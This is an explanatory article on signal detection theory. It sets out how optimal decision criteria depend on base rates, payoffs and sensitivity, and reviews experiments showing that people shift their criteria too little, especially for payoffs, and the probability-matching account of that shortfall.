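# Why people shift their decision criteria less than base rates and payoffs warrant

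## What is a decision criterion, and where should it be placed?

A decision criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before saying that something is present. Radiologists apply one when they look for tumours on a mammogram, as do baggage screeners looking for weapons and laboratory volunteers listening for a faint tone under a hiss. The evidence in these tasks is never conclusive, so any criterion leads to some errors. Lowering the criterion reduces misses but increases false alarms. The best criterion depends on how often the target is present and how serious each kind of error is. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of such decisions that took its modern form in the early 1950s, includes a formula for calculating it.

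When the thing people are looking for becomes rarer, or false alarms have worse consequences, they correctly raise their cutoff, but usually by less than the formula requires. Experimenters have reported this for more than half a century, and a recent study, *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, found it again. The cause is still disputed, and much of the dispute is about what the formula assumes and what exactly it maximises.

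### Two bell curves and a cutoff

*Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia entry by Wixted (2026), traces the idea behind the theory to Gustav Fechner. In 1860, Fechner tried to explain why people comparing two nearly equal weights sometimes pick the lighter one as the heavier. He proposed that the same weight feels slightly different from one lift to the next because the nervous system adds random noise to the sensation. On this view, people pick the lighter weight because it felt heavier that time, not because they are guessing.

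Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street and wondering whether a person is approaching. The observer may hear something like footsteps, see a rough outline or smell a trace of perfume. In the model, the brain combines these cues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be larger when somebody is there, but it varies between occasions even when the true situation is the same, partly because fog and light vary and partly because neural responses do.

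So there are two possible states of the world, *signal* (somebody is there) and *noise* (nobody is), and on each trial the observer receives one number. Over many noise trials the numbers form a bell curve, the normal distribution of elementary statistics. Over many signal trials they form a second bell curve, which in the standard model has the same width and sits further to the right. The two curves overlap, and in the overlap no rule can be right every time. The observer picks a point on the evidence scale, the criterion, and says "signal" when the number lies above it and "noise" when it lies below. Four things can then happen:

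| | Observer says "signal" | Observer says "noise" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal trial | Hit | Miss |
| Noise trial | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Only two of the four rates are independent, because hits and misses add up to all the signal trials, and false alarms and correct rejections add up to all the noise trials. Researchers therefore use the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F), and compute two other measures from them.

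One is sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime": the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It reflects how good the evidence is. The other is the criterion, c, which is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the peaks. The conversion uses z, the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In the form that Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give:

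$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

A positive c means a strict observer, one who needs a lot of evidence before saying "signal". A negative c means a lenient one. At zero the observer is neutral. (Landy measures c from the peak of the noise curve instead, which makes every value larger by half of d'. Anyone comparing papers has to check which convention is in use.)

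Wixted's example of a memory test shows why both numbers are useful. People study 25 faces and later have to pick them out from among 25 new ones. Participant A correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces but also 50% of the new ones. B's memory is as good as A's, since both have a d' of about 2. Averaged over old and new faces, B is right only 74% of the time, compared with 84% for A, because B says "old" on much weaker evidence. This difference appears in c, which is 0 for A and about −1 for B.

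If B gradually became stricter, B's hit and false-alarm rates would both fall and would eventually equal A's. The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, is the set of all pairs of hit and false-alarm rates that an observer with a fixed d' can produce by changing the criterion. It is usually plotted as hit rate against false-alarm rate. Sensitivity determines which curve an observer is on, and the criterion determines the observer's position on that curve.

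Landy works through a more ordinary example, with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials. The rates are 0.783 and 0.35, the z-scores are 0.784 and −0.385, and d' is 1.17. Measured from the midpoint, c is −0.20, so this observer is slightly lenient. The calculation fails if someone makes no false alarms or never misses, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common fix is to add half a trial to each of the four cells, which lowers d' only to 1.15 here.

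There is a second way to describe the same cutoff, and it is the one that gave sluggish beta its name. *Beta* is the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at the criterion. It is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that exact strength of evidence is on a signal trial than on a noise trial. At the midpoint the curves cross and beta is 1. To the right of it beta rises. The link to c takes one line of algebra. Put the peaks at −d'/2 and +d'/2, and take the logarithm of each curve's height at c:

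$$\ln\beta = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(c - \tfrac{d'}{2}\bigr)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(c + \tfrac{d'}{2}\bigr)^2 = c\,d'$$

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give an example in which d' = 1 and c = 1, so beta is 2.7. For Landy's observer, beta is about 0.79, so the observer says "signal" even on some evidence that is a little more typical of noise than of signal.

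### The best place for the cutoff

Whether Landy's observer should be doing that depends on the base rate, which is how often signals occur, and on the payoffs.

Give each of the four outcomes a value V, in money or points or whatever matters to the observer. The observer has just received evidence x and must choose an answer. The expected value of each answer is:

$$\text{"signal"}:\quad P(\text{signal}\mid x)\,V_{\text{hit}} + P(\text{noise}\mid x)\,V_{\text{false alarm}}$$

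$$\text{"noise"}:\quad P(\text{signal}\mid x)\,V_{\text{miss}} + P(\text{noise}\mid x)\,V_{\text{correct rejection}}$$

Saying "signal" is the better choice when the first line exceeds the second. Collecting terms, and assuming that a right answer is always worth more than a wrong one, that happens when

$$\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid x)}{P(\text{noise}\mid x)} > \frac{V_{\text{correct rejection}} - V_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} - V_{\text{miss}}}$$

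The right-hand side is the *payoff ratio*, which is the difference in payoff between a correct and an incorrect answer on a noise trial, divided by the same difference on a signal trial. A bonus that the observer collects on every noise trial, whatever the answer, therefore doesn't affect the ratio.

The left-hand side is the odds of a signal *after* seeing the evidence. By Bayes's theorem these equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Moving the prior odds across gives the rule in terms of the likelihood ratio alone. Say "signal" when it exceeds

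$$\beta_{\text{opt}} = \frac{P(\text{noise})}{P(\text{signal})} \times \frac{V_{\text{correct rejection}} - V_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} - V_{\text{miss}}}$$

and, since ln beta is c times d', the best cutoff on the evidence scale is

$$c_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\ln\beta_{\text{opt}}}{d'}$$

When signal and noise are equally common and the stakes are equal, the optimal beta is 1, which puts the cutoff at the neutral point. The cutoff should be higher when signals are rare or the penalty for false alarms is large, and lower when the penalty for misses is large. In Meyer and Kuchar's illustration, signal and noise are equally likely, d' is 1, and the penalty for a false alarm is half that for a miss. The optimal beta is therefore 0.5, and the cutoff should be 0.69 below the neutral point.

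Because the two ratios multiply, their logarithms add:

$$\ln\beta_{\text{opt}} = \ln\frac{P(\text{noise})}{P(\text{signal})} + \ln(\text{payoff ratio})$$

Base rates and payoffs therefore move the cutoff independently, and a 3:1 base rate moves it exactly as far as a 3:1 payoff ratio does. When both ratios are 3:1 in favour of "noise", optimal beta is 9, and at d' = 1 the cutoff belongs 2.20 standard deviations above neutral. When one favours "noise" and the other favours "signal" by the same ratio, they cancel. Landy points out that base rates and payoffs conflict for airport screeners and radiologists, whose targets are rare, which favours a strict cutoff, but terrible to miss, which favours a lenient one. If one bag in a thousand held a weapon, and the stakes on a bag with a weapon were 999 times those on a harmless bag, the best cutoff would be the neutral one.

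Because of the division by d', an observer with poor evidence should move the cutoff further than an observer with good evidence, given the same base rate and payoffs. At an optimal beta of 3, the right shift is 0.55 standard deviations when d' is 2, but 2.20 when d' is 0.5. The less well an observer can tell the two states apart, the more they should rely on the odds and the stakes. Locke and Robinson discuss a task, from an experiment by Aylward, Hales and colleagues, in which correctly identifying a high tone earned four times as much as correctly identifying a low one. The listeners were very good at telling the tones apart, with a d' of about 3.5, so the optimal cutoff was only 0.4 standard deviations below neutral, treating the high tone as the signal. At a d' of 1, it would have been 1.39 below.

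Two people with different sensitivities can therefore have the same c while one is much closer to their own optimum. To compare people or tasks, Locke and Robinson recommend ln beta, whose optimal value does not depend on d'.

### The same shift for two reasons

Take an observer with d' = 1 and an optimal beta of 3. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the cutoff should be 1.10 standard deviations above the neutral midpoint. Moving it there cuts the false-alarm rate from 31% to 5.5%, but also cuts the hit rate from 69% to 27%. Even an optimal observer will therefore miss nearly three signals in four, which may help explain why people find the optimal cutoff uncomfortable.

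What that shift does to the observer's results depends on where the 3 came from. Suppose first that it came from the base rate: noise trials are three times as common as signal trials, and every correct answer is worth the same. Accuracy at the neutral cutoff is 69%. At the optimal cutoff it is three quarters of 94.5% plus one quarter of 27.5%, or 78%. (Ignoring the evidence completely and always saying "noise" would score 75%.)

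Now suppose that signal and noise are equally common, but a correct rejection earns three points, a hit earns one, and errors earn nothing. Optimal beta is again 3, so the cutoff belongs in the same place. But accuracy is now the average of the 94.5% correct-rejection rate and the 27.5% hit rate, which is 61%. The observer makes more errors than with a neutral cutoff but earns more points on average.

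| | Neutral cutoff (c = 0) | Optimal cutoff (c = 1.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 69% | 27% |
| False-alarm rate | 31% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy, if the cause is a 3:1 base rate | 69% | 78% |
| Accuracy, if the cause is a 3:1 payoff | 69% | 61% |
| Points per 100 trials, if the cause is a 3:1 payoff | 138 | 155 |

The ROC curve also shows why the cutoff belongs where it does. As Meyer and Kuchar note, the slope of the curve at the optimal point equals optimal beta. The slope is the number of percentage points of hit rate the observer gains by accepting one more point of false-alarm rate. At the neutral cutoff, the slope is 1. But if noise trials are three times as common as signal trials, an extra point of false-alarm rate adds three times as many errors as an extra point of hit rate removes. The observer should therefore make the cutoff stricter until each extra point of false-alarm rate would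 add three points of hit rate. The same argument applies to a 3:1 payoff, with lost payoff in place of errors.

The example also shows that a strategy is optimal only for a particular goal, as Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) stress in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. For an observer who cares only about being right, the best cutoff is the logarithm of the base-rate odds divided by d', whatever the payoffs. This cutoff also earns the most points in the base-rate version of the example, but in the payoff version it differs from the points-maximising cutoff by the full 1.10 standard deviations. A person who cares about both goals might well choose a cutoff between the two. Optimal beta, with no further qualification, means the value that maximises expected payoff.

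The rule "say 'signal' when the likelihood ratio exceeds optimal beta" holds for curves of any shape, but converting it into a single cutoff at ln beta over d' requires normal curves of equal width. Landy describes a case in which the signal curve is three times as wide as the noise curve, so the two curves cross twice. Under equal base rates and stakes, the best rule is then to say "signal" for both very strong and very weak evidence, since both extremes are more typical of signal trials. Using the formula also requires knowing the base rate, the payoffs and the two curves, which a volunteer in an experiment has to learn from the experimenter or through practice.

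### Three meanings of "conservative"

Researchers usually call people's tendency to shift their criteria too little *conservatism*, or conservative criterion placement. The term is confusing because they use it for at least three different things.

In the sense that matters here, a conservative criterion lies between the neutral point and the optimal one: the observer has moved the right way and stopped too soon. Locke and Robinson define it like this, and their tone task supplies an instance. The optimum was −0.4, and the average cutoff of the healthy control group was −0.13. (A second group, people with anxiety or low mood, averaged +0.05. That is further still from the optimum, but it lies slightly on the wrong side of neutral, so strictly it falls outside the definition.)

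In the second sense, a conservative observer is reluctant to say "signal" at all. Wixted uses the word this way, with "liberal" as its opposite, while Landy uses it both ways in a single chapter. The words *strict* and *lenient* avoid this ambiguity, which matters because the two senses can conflict. When signals are rare and the best cutoff is +1.10, an observer whose cutoff is +0.50 is conservative in the first sense but too *lenient* compared with the optimum, and will give too many false alarms. When signals are common and the best cutoff is −1.10, an observer whose cutoff is −0.50 falls short by the same amount but is too *strict*, and will miss too many signals. Stopping too close to neutral can therefore produce either error, depending on which way the cutoff should have moved.

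The third sense of "conservative" comes from research on how people revise probabilities. Suppose signal and noise are equally likely at first, and a piece of evidence is three times as probable under signal as under noise. The probability of a signal should then rise from 50% to 75%. Someone who raises it only to 60% has revised their belief too little and is conservative in this sense.

Underweighting the evidence sounds like the same failing as the first one, but alone it would have the opposite effect on the cutoff. Imagine an observer who gives the base rate its full weight but treats 9:1 evidence for a signal as if it were 3:1. If the base rate favours noise by 3:1, this observer will say "signal" only when the evidence reaches 9:1. At d' = 1, that puts the cutoff at 2.20 instead of 1.10, which is too far from neutral. This failing therefore can't by itself explain why people keep their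 cutoffs too close to neutral.

Engineers call conservatism in the first sense "sluggish beta". The name is a little misleading, since the problem is how far beta moves, not how fast. Meyer and Kuchar cite the 2013 edition of *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, a textbook by Wickens and colleagues, for the phrase, but it is older than that edition. Chi and Drury (1998), in *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*, used "sluggish beta phenomenon" when they modelled how ten people accepted or rejected computer-generated microchips. The phrase may come from an earlier edition of the textbook, but its origin is unclear.

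## How far short of the optimum do people fall?

A convenient measure of the shortfall is the *share of the optimal shift*, which is how far a person's cutoff moved from neutral divided by how far it should have moved. With a d' of 1 and a 3:1 base rate, for example, the optimal shift is 1.10 standard deviations, so someone who moves the cutoff by 0.77 has a share of 70%. The share is the same whether it is calculated from ln beta or from c, because d' cancels. A share above 100% means the person overshot, and a negative share means they moved the cutoff the wrong way.

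A share of the optimal shift can also be converted back into odds. A person who makes 70% of the optimal shift at 3:1 behaves as an optimal observer would at about 2.2:1 (3^0.7 to 1).

In a large 2026 experiment, people shifted their criteria by roughly three quarters of the optimal amount for base rates and one third for payoffs. The payoff figure is fairly solid. The base-rate figure assumes the odds that the experimenters announced, and people shifted too far when judged against the odds actually used.

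### Paying people to report what they perceive

Psychologists began paying volunteers in detection experiments to make sure that their answers reflected what they perceived, not to test how well they made decisions. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) describe this problem in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*. Early laboratories had relied on careful training, which did not impress von Winterfeldt and Edwards, who remarked that two years are enough to teach a willing graduate student to report practically anything. In the mid-1950s, signal detection researchers instead set payoffs so that volunteers earned the most by making good use of the evidence, and assumed that volunteers would follow their own interest. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards called this "validation by cupidity" and, despite their reservations, thought that it had no serious competitor.

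With a payoff table, listeners know how many false alarms a miss is worth. If a miss counts for three points and a false alarm for one, they don't have to guess, as they would if told only "Try not to miss anything." Once the payoffs and base rates were explicit, anyone could work out the best cutoff and compare it with the one that people used.

Researchers found early on that people adjust their criteria too little. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews several decades of such experiments, and the earliest report of this on its list is a 1956 paper by Tanner, who had helped introduce the rewarded experiments two years before. Green and Swets described the same thing in their 1966 book on signal detection, as did Ulehla that year for both base rates and payoffs.

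These experiments differ in how volunteers learn the base rate. In some, one state is more common over a long run of trials, and people have to notice this themselves. They might fall short only because they never learned the base rate properly. In others, including Ulehla's, the experimenter announces the odds before each trial. According to Rahnev and Denison, people fall short there too, so slow learning can't fully explain the shortfall.

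People might also misplace the cutoff because they misjudge the two bell curves, however well they understand the odds. In an ordinary detection task nobody can see the curves, because much of the noise arises inside the observer. Lee and Janke avoided this problem in 1964 and 1965 by using "externally distributed" samples, stimuli whose variation the experimenters had put in themselves. They therefore knew the curves and could show volunteers plenty of examples, but people's cutoffs still stopped somewhere between neutral and the optimum. Healy and Kubovy, who used numbers as stimuli in 1981, also found that base rates moved people closer to the optimum than payoffs did, even when both called for the same shift. Most later comparisons agree.

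In detection and sorting tasks, people use the base rate but shift their criterion too little. This is a milder error than the "base-rate neglect" found in story problems, where people read what percentage of a population has a disease and then often ignore the figure.

### Eight observers in Texas

A University of Texas experiment published in 2001 compared base rates and payoffs in the same eight observers. They saw a dot in a square on a screen and decided whether it belonged to category A or category B. The dot positions in each category followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 42 pixels. In the hard version of the task, the category averages were 42 pixels apart, so d' was 1. In the easy version, they were 90 pixels apart, and the experimenters put d' at 2.16.

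The observers first practised with equal base rates and equal payoffs. Before each later session, their accuracy again had to be within two percentage points of the best possible. By the end of their first practice session in each version, their average beta was 1.04 in the hard version and 1.09 in the easy one, and the optimal value was 1. They evidently knew what the categories looked like, so any later shortfall must have had another cause.

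The experimenters then varied the base rates and payoffs. In one condition A was three times as common as B. In another the categories were equally common, but a correct "A" earned three cents and a correct "B" one cent. A further condition combined the two, and in the last two conditions the base rates favored one category while the payoffs favored the other. Errors earned nothing. Every condition began with 480 trials with feedback, which showed what the observer had earned and what a correct answer would have earned. The experimenters estimated each observer's beta from the final 120 trials, which had no feedback.

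The table gives the median of the eight observers' estimates, and the share of the optimal shift that it implies.

| What favoured category A | Optimal beta | Median beta at d' = 1 | Share | Median beta at d' = 2.16 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 base rate | 3 | 2.41 | 80% | 2.77 | 93% |
| 3:1 payoff | 3 | 1.42 | 32% | 2.27 | 74% |
| Both | 9 | 3.13 | 52% | 5.22 | 75% |

People came closer to the optimum when responding to base rates than to payoffs, and the difference was much larger in the hard version. For both base rates and payoffs, they came closer in the easy version than in the hard one.

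The optimal cutoff lies further out when d' is low, so an observer who makes the same share of the shift in both versions will be more than twice as far from the optimum, measured in c, in the hard one. Some of the statistical tests behind the second result used that distance, and would have shown a difference even if people had made the same share of the shift in both versions. But the shares themselves, which don't have this problem, were also larger in the easy version. Observers earned a larger percentage of the best possible winnings there too, as the experimenters had expected, because a misplaced cutoff reduces winnings more in the easy version. They noted that earlier researchers had often used tasks with a d' of 1, and so may have made people look worse than they would in other tasks.

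Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. Of the 32 estimates from conditions that changed only the base rate or only the payoff, 22 lie between neutral and the optimum, and seven overshoot. One observer didn't move at all in response to base rates in the easy version, and another moved the wrong way for payoffs in both versions. The most extreme observer treated a 3:1 base rate as if it were 15:1. Each estimate rests on only 120 trials, so some of this variation is chance. Some probably also reflects personal bias toward one answer. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who judged which way a pattern was tilted, with nothing to favour either answer, and found a significant bias in 57 of 68 sessions. These biases were fairly stable from one day to the next. In Texas, the conditions that changed only one factor always favoured category A, so a lasting bias toward either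 category would look like too much or too little adjustment.

### When base rates and payoffs combine

People who underweight both base rates and payoffs could still combine them as the formula does, by adding their logarithms. In the hard version, the median observer treated the 3:1 base rate as 2.41 and the 3:1 payoff as 1.42. If observers combined them this way, the median observer would have treated the two together as about 3.4, but the median estimate for the combination was 3.13. In the easy version, the same calculation gives about 6.3, and the median estimate was 5.22.

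Those figures seem to support additivity well, but they slightly overstate the case because the model fitted to some observers assumed it. The experimenters also tested whether each observer's answers fitted an additive model as well as one that left the combined cutoff free. For the condition in which both influences favoured A, the additive model was good enough in 11 of 16 cases, including seven of the eight in the easy version. When they included the conditions where base rate and payoff conflicted, additivity failed in 23 of 48 cases. In an earlier experiment with four observers who had far more practice, it failed in only a quarter of cases. Additivity therefore describes average behaviour fairly well but is unreliable for individuals.

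In the conflicting conditions, the 3:1 base rate and the 3:1 payoff cancel, so the optimal cutoff is neutral. An observer who underweighted both equally would still use that cutoff and would look optimal by accident. But people underweight payoffs more than base rates, so their cutoffs should favor the more common category, and 27 of the 32 estimates in these conditions did. In the hard version, when A was the more common category, the median beta was 1.6, compared with an optimum of 1.

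Airport screeners and radiologists also face base rates and payoffs that conflict. If they weighted the two as these observers did, their cutoffs would be too strict and they would miss too many targets. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the Texas experiment tested only eight people sorting dots, and its base rates were much less extreme than those at an airport.

### A larger test in 2026

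*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports an experiment with many more participants and much less practice. The 319 participants, recruited online, saw two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and had to say which had more. On some trials, a cue indicated that one side was three times more likely to be correct. On others, it indicated that a correct answer would earn three points on one side and one point on the other. The cue appeared either before the squares or after them, with the prompt to answer. Wrong answers carried no penalty. Participants were not told after each trial whether they had been correct, but their points counted towards a bonus at the end.

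Every biased cue called for a beta of 3. The experimenters worked out each person's optimal cutoff from that person's d' and compared it with the cutoff the person used. These are the medians for cues favouring the left side (where c should be positive) and the right side (where it should be negative):

| Cue | Left: observed and optimal c | Share | Right: observed and optimal c | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
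| Odds, shown before | 0.58 and 0.76 | 76% | −0.55 and −0.79 | 70% |
| Odds, shown after | 0.75 and 0.95 | 79% | −0.67 and −0.91 | 74% |
| Points, shown before | 0.19 and 0.69 | 28% | −0.23 and −0.67 | 34% |
| Points, shown after | 0.30 and 0.73 | 41% | −0.23 and −0.74 | 31% |

All eight shortfalls are far too large and consistent to be due to chance. People behaved as if odds of 3:1 were between 2.2:1 and 2.4:1, and as if a 3:1 payoff were between 1.4:1 and 1.6:1. Showing the cue before rather than after the squares made no reliable difference to the size of the shift. The shares of the optimal shift that people achieved are also close to the 80% and 32% from the hard version in Texas, even though the two experiments have little in common.

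The expectation cues, however, overstated the odds. If one side is three times more likely, a cue favouring it should be right 75% of the time, but the experimenters made it right on 66% of trials to get enough trials on which it was wrong. The true odds were therefore 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94 to 1. The optimal shift is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, which drops from 1.10 to 0.66, so each optimal cutoff in the first two rows should be multiplied by about 0.60. The optimum of 0.76 becomes 0.46, which means the median person, at 0.58, shifted too far. Across the four expectation figures, the shares of the optimum become 115% to 131%.

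The right comparison depends on the question. Without feedback, people were unlikely to discover the true odds, and their cutoffs were the same in both halves of the experiment, so they probably more or less believed the cue. In that case the announced odds are the fair test of how well they used what they knew, and they shifted too little. But a participant who discounted the cue would have scored more points than one who believed it and applied the formula perfectly, and would still have counted as conservative by that test. The reward cues don't have this problem, because a reward shown as three points was worth three points. Using the true odds also widens the contrast between expectations and rewards.

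The choice of d' also affects the estimated shortfall, though less. People's d' was somewhat lower on trials with a biased cue than with a neutral one, and the experimenters used the lower figure to calculate the optimum. Using the neutral-cue figure would make the optimum less extreme and the shortfall smaller.

Mixing the cues might also have kept people from shifting their cutoffs far enough. A cue favouring the left could follow one favouring the right, with neutral cues in between, so participants had to keep changing their cutoff. Rahnev and Denison describe experiments with mixtures of faint and clear targets in which people seemed to settle on one compromise cutoff, even though the experimenters told them on every trial which kind to expect. Participants here may have done something similar. Mixing would not explain why rewards shifted cutoffs so much less than expectations did, because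 the cues were mixed in the same way for both. It also cannot explain the Texas results, because observers there spent a whole session on each condition and mostly still fell short.

In a fifth condition, participants chose a side and then said whether they were 50–75% or 75–100% sure. The 75% boundary corresponds to odds of 3:1, so high confidence in one side should require evidence as strong as that needed to override a 3:1 cue for the other. The median cutoffs were 0.73 and −0.82, against optimal values of 2.00 and −2.22, so people claimed high confidence on evidence that was too weak to justify it. These cutoffs were further apart than in any of the cue conditions, which is why the experimenters described the shift as largest for confidence. But it was only about 37% of the optimal shift, close to the figure for rewards. The optimal cutoffs were so far apart because d' at the confidence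 boundary was low, about 0.5, compared with roughly 1.2 to 1.6 for the cues.

The experimenters were mainly interested in *computational noise*, or random variation in the cutoff from one trial to the next. They fitted a model in which cutoffs further from neutral vary more, and found no significant difference in noise between any two of the five conditions. Less steady reward-based cutoffs therefore don't seem to explain why people shift less for rewards. The experimenters instead suspected that people like to be right, even when being wrong pays better. The noise estimates are rough, since each person saw only 50 trials of each cue type in a condition and the model fits used between 123 and 155 people per condition, but a sizeable difference should still have shown up.

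### Exceptions

Rahnev and Denison also list results that go against the general pattern. In 1998 Maddox and Bohil reported that, with complex categories, people sometimes relied on the base rate *more* than they should have. In 1966 Green and Swets found that adjustments to payoffs were closer to the optimum than adjustments to base rates, the opposite of what almost everyone has found since. And in 2009 Feng and colleagues reported extreme shifts in response to payoffs from two monkeys after a very large number of sessions.

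The monkeys' results raise the possibility that people would shift further with enough practice. The Texas observers did move towards the optimum during a session, though not very far. But there were only two monkeys, and they differ from student volunteers in more than practice. The Green and Swets result is harder to interpret because it conflicts with at least half a dozen experiments that found base rates easier than payoffs. It suggests that this ordering may not always hold.

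The form of the payoff also matters, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose a correct "A" earns three points and a wrong answer on an A trial earns nothing. If the correct answer instead earned two points and the wrong one lost one, the difference would still be three points, so the optimal cutoff would be the same. Yet Rahnev and Denison cite three experiments in which people's cutoffs were further from the optimum when errors lost points than when they earned nothing. Neither the Texas experiment nor the 2026 one penalised errors, so both may understate the shortfall in settings where mistakes do harm.

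### Weaker evidence and longer odds

Optimal behaviour looks odd when the evidence is weak. At a d' of 0.5 and an optimal beta of 3, for example, an optimal observer would give the less favoured answer on fewer than 3% of the trials where that answer was correct.

In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, Ackermann and Landy (2015) first measured how much contrast each person needed to tell, with a d' of 0.5 or 1, which of two noisy patches contained a faint striped target. They then varied both the probability that the target would be on each side and the reward for finding it there. People divided their answers between the sides more evenly than they should have. The way participants were selected may have added to this. Before the detection task, volunteers chose between lotteries, and Ackermann and Landy sent home six whose choices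 their model could not describe. One of the six had calculated the expected winnings, and might well have done better than most at the detection task.

*Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* tested 75 participants, some autistic and some not, with unequal base rates. It varied the strength of the evidence in finer steps, using seven levels of contrast. The lower the contrast, the further people's cutoffs were from the optimum, and the two groups did not differ. But the paper measures the gap in units of c, so part of the increase comes from the choice of unit. At an optimal beta of 3, someone who makes 75% of the optimal shift at every level of contrast will have a gap of 0.14 standard deviations when d' is 2 and 0.55 when d' is 0.5. The Texas shares are better evidence that weak signals make people do worse, at least for d'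 between 1 and 2.16.

Rahnev and Denison report that people become more suboptimal as base rates or payoffs get more lopsided, citing Green and Swets and a 2003 experiment by Bohil and Maddox. But the distance from the optimal criterion would grow even if people always made the same share of the optimal shift. At a d' of 1 and a constant share of 75%, the gap is 0.27 at 3:1, 0.55 at 9:1 and 1.15 at 99:1. To show that people respond proportionally less to longer odds, one would have to find that the share itself falls.

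The Texas experiment allows a partial check, because optimal beta was 9 when both influences favoured A. The gap was widest there. People made 52% of the optimal shift in the hard version and 75% in the easy one. The corresponding base-rate and payoff shares averaged slightly more, at 56% in the hard version and about 84% in the easy one. The difference may reflect a slight decline, or it may be chance, since there were only eight people. The test is also imperfect because a 3:1 base rate combined with a 3:1 payoff may not feel like a single 9:1 base rate. So the distance from the optimum grows as the odds lengthen, but it is less clear that people also make a smaller share of the shift.

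## Are people matching their answers to the base rate?

Suppose a light comes on randomly, at the left on three quarters of trials and at the right on the rest. The best strategy is to guess "left" every time, which is correct on 75% of trials. People often guess "left" on only about three quarters of trials, which makes them correct about 62.5% of the time. Psychologists call this *probability matching*, because people give each answer about as often as it is correct.

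In a detection task where a quarter of trials contain a signal, someone who matched would say "signal" on a quarter of trials. Their cutoff would be on the correct side of neutral but well short of the optimum, so matching could explain why people shift their cutoffs too little. For base rates, matching predicts roughly the observed shortfall in some experiments, though people with long practice at one base rate shift further than it predicts. For payoffs, where the shortfall is usually larger, matching makes no prediction without further assumptions.

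### A cutoff or a weighted coin

There are two ways to match, and they are easy to confuse. In the version that Thomas and Legge proposed in 1970, the observer uses an ordinary fixed cutoff but puts it where the share of "signal" answers equals the share of signals. With a d' of 1 and noise on 75% of trials, the cutoff has to satisfy

$$0.75\,\bigl[1-\Phi(c+0.5)\bigr] + 0.25\,\bigl[1-\Phi(c-0.5)\bigr] = 0.25$$

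where 1 − Φ is the area of the standard bell curve above a point. The solution is c = 0.48, which is a beta of about 1.6. The optimum is 1.10, a beta of 3, so the matcher makes 44% of the optimal shift.

The gap between matching and the optimal shift narrows as the evidence improves. In the easy version of the Texas experiment, where d' was 2.16, a matcher makes 68% of the optimal shift. An observer who never made a mistake would match automatically, because they would give each answer as often as it was correct.

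The other version has no cutoff. The observer works out how likely a signal is, given the evidence, and then in effect tosses a coin weighted to that probability. If the evidence makes a signal 70% likely, the observer says "signal" with a probability of 70%. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, call this posterior probability matching. It also makes the overall share of "signal" answers equal to the base rate, because these probabilities average out to the base rate over many trials. But it wastes evidence, as the same example shows:

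| d' = 1, signals on 25% of trials | "Signal" answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral cutoff | 40% | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Matching with a fixed cutoff | 25% | 51% | 16% | 75% | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Matching with a weighted coin | 25% | 38% | 21% | 69% | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Optimal cutoff | 11% | 27% | 5.5% | 78% | 1.00 | 1.10 |

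An experimenter who assumed that the coin-tosser had a cutoff would find a conservative cutoff and a d' only half as large as the evidence allows.

In 1971, Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky tested whether people use a fixed cutoff or a probabilistic rule, which leaves some answers to chance. Their task had no sensory component, so perceptual noise couldn't explain inconsistent answers. They found that the results fitted a fixed cutoff and rejected the probabilistic rule. Murray and colleagues tested the same question in perception by showing people the same stimuli twice. Someone who answers by chance when the evidence is weak would often contradict their first answer the second time. Practised observers were more consistent than that, but Murray and colleagues left open whether inexperienced people answer by chance.

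The Texas observers are also unlikely to have done so. Before each session of the hard version, they had to reach 67% accuracy with equal base rates, where a coin-tosser would average 60%. Someone could pass by luck once or twice, but hardly every time.

### How often do people say "signal"?

The fixed-cutoff version is harder to dismiss. Parks proposed it in 1966, and Creelman and Donaldson in 1968, before Thomas and Legge. Dusoir (1975) reexamined their evidence in *Treatments of bias in detection and recognition models* and found it weak.

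Some of matching's apparent successes came from experiments in which half the trials contained a signal. Anyone with a neutral cutoff says "signal" about half the time in such an experiment, so the result fits matching but also most other theories. Parks's rule fitted the average results of groups, but a group can match even if none of its members do, as long as some say "signal" more often than signals occur and others say it less often. Parks and Natsoulas (1969), in *Idiosyncratic Exceptions To the Probability-Matching Decision-Rule in Visual Discrimination*, themselves reported exceptions among the 124 people they tested.

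Results for individuals were messier. Creelman and Donaldson had two people judge line lengths at base rates from 5% to 95%. When the stakes rose tenfold, one person gave one of the answers too rarely at every base rate. Thomas and Legge relied on data from two listeners in an older experiment. One listener's hit or false-alarm rate could differ by 0.2 between sessions at the same base rate. The other was consistent but shifted further than matching required on seven of eight points. These results come from too few people to refute matching, but Dusoir was right that they offer it little support.

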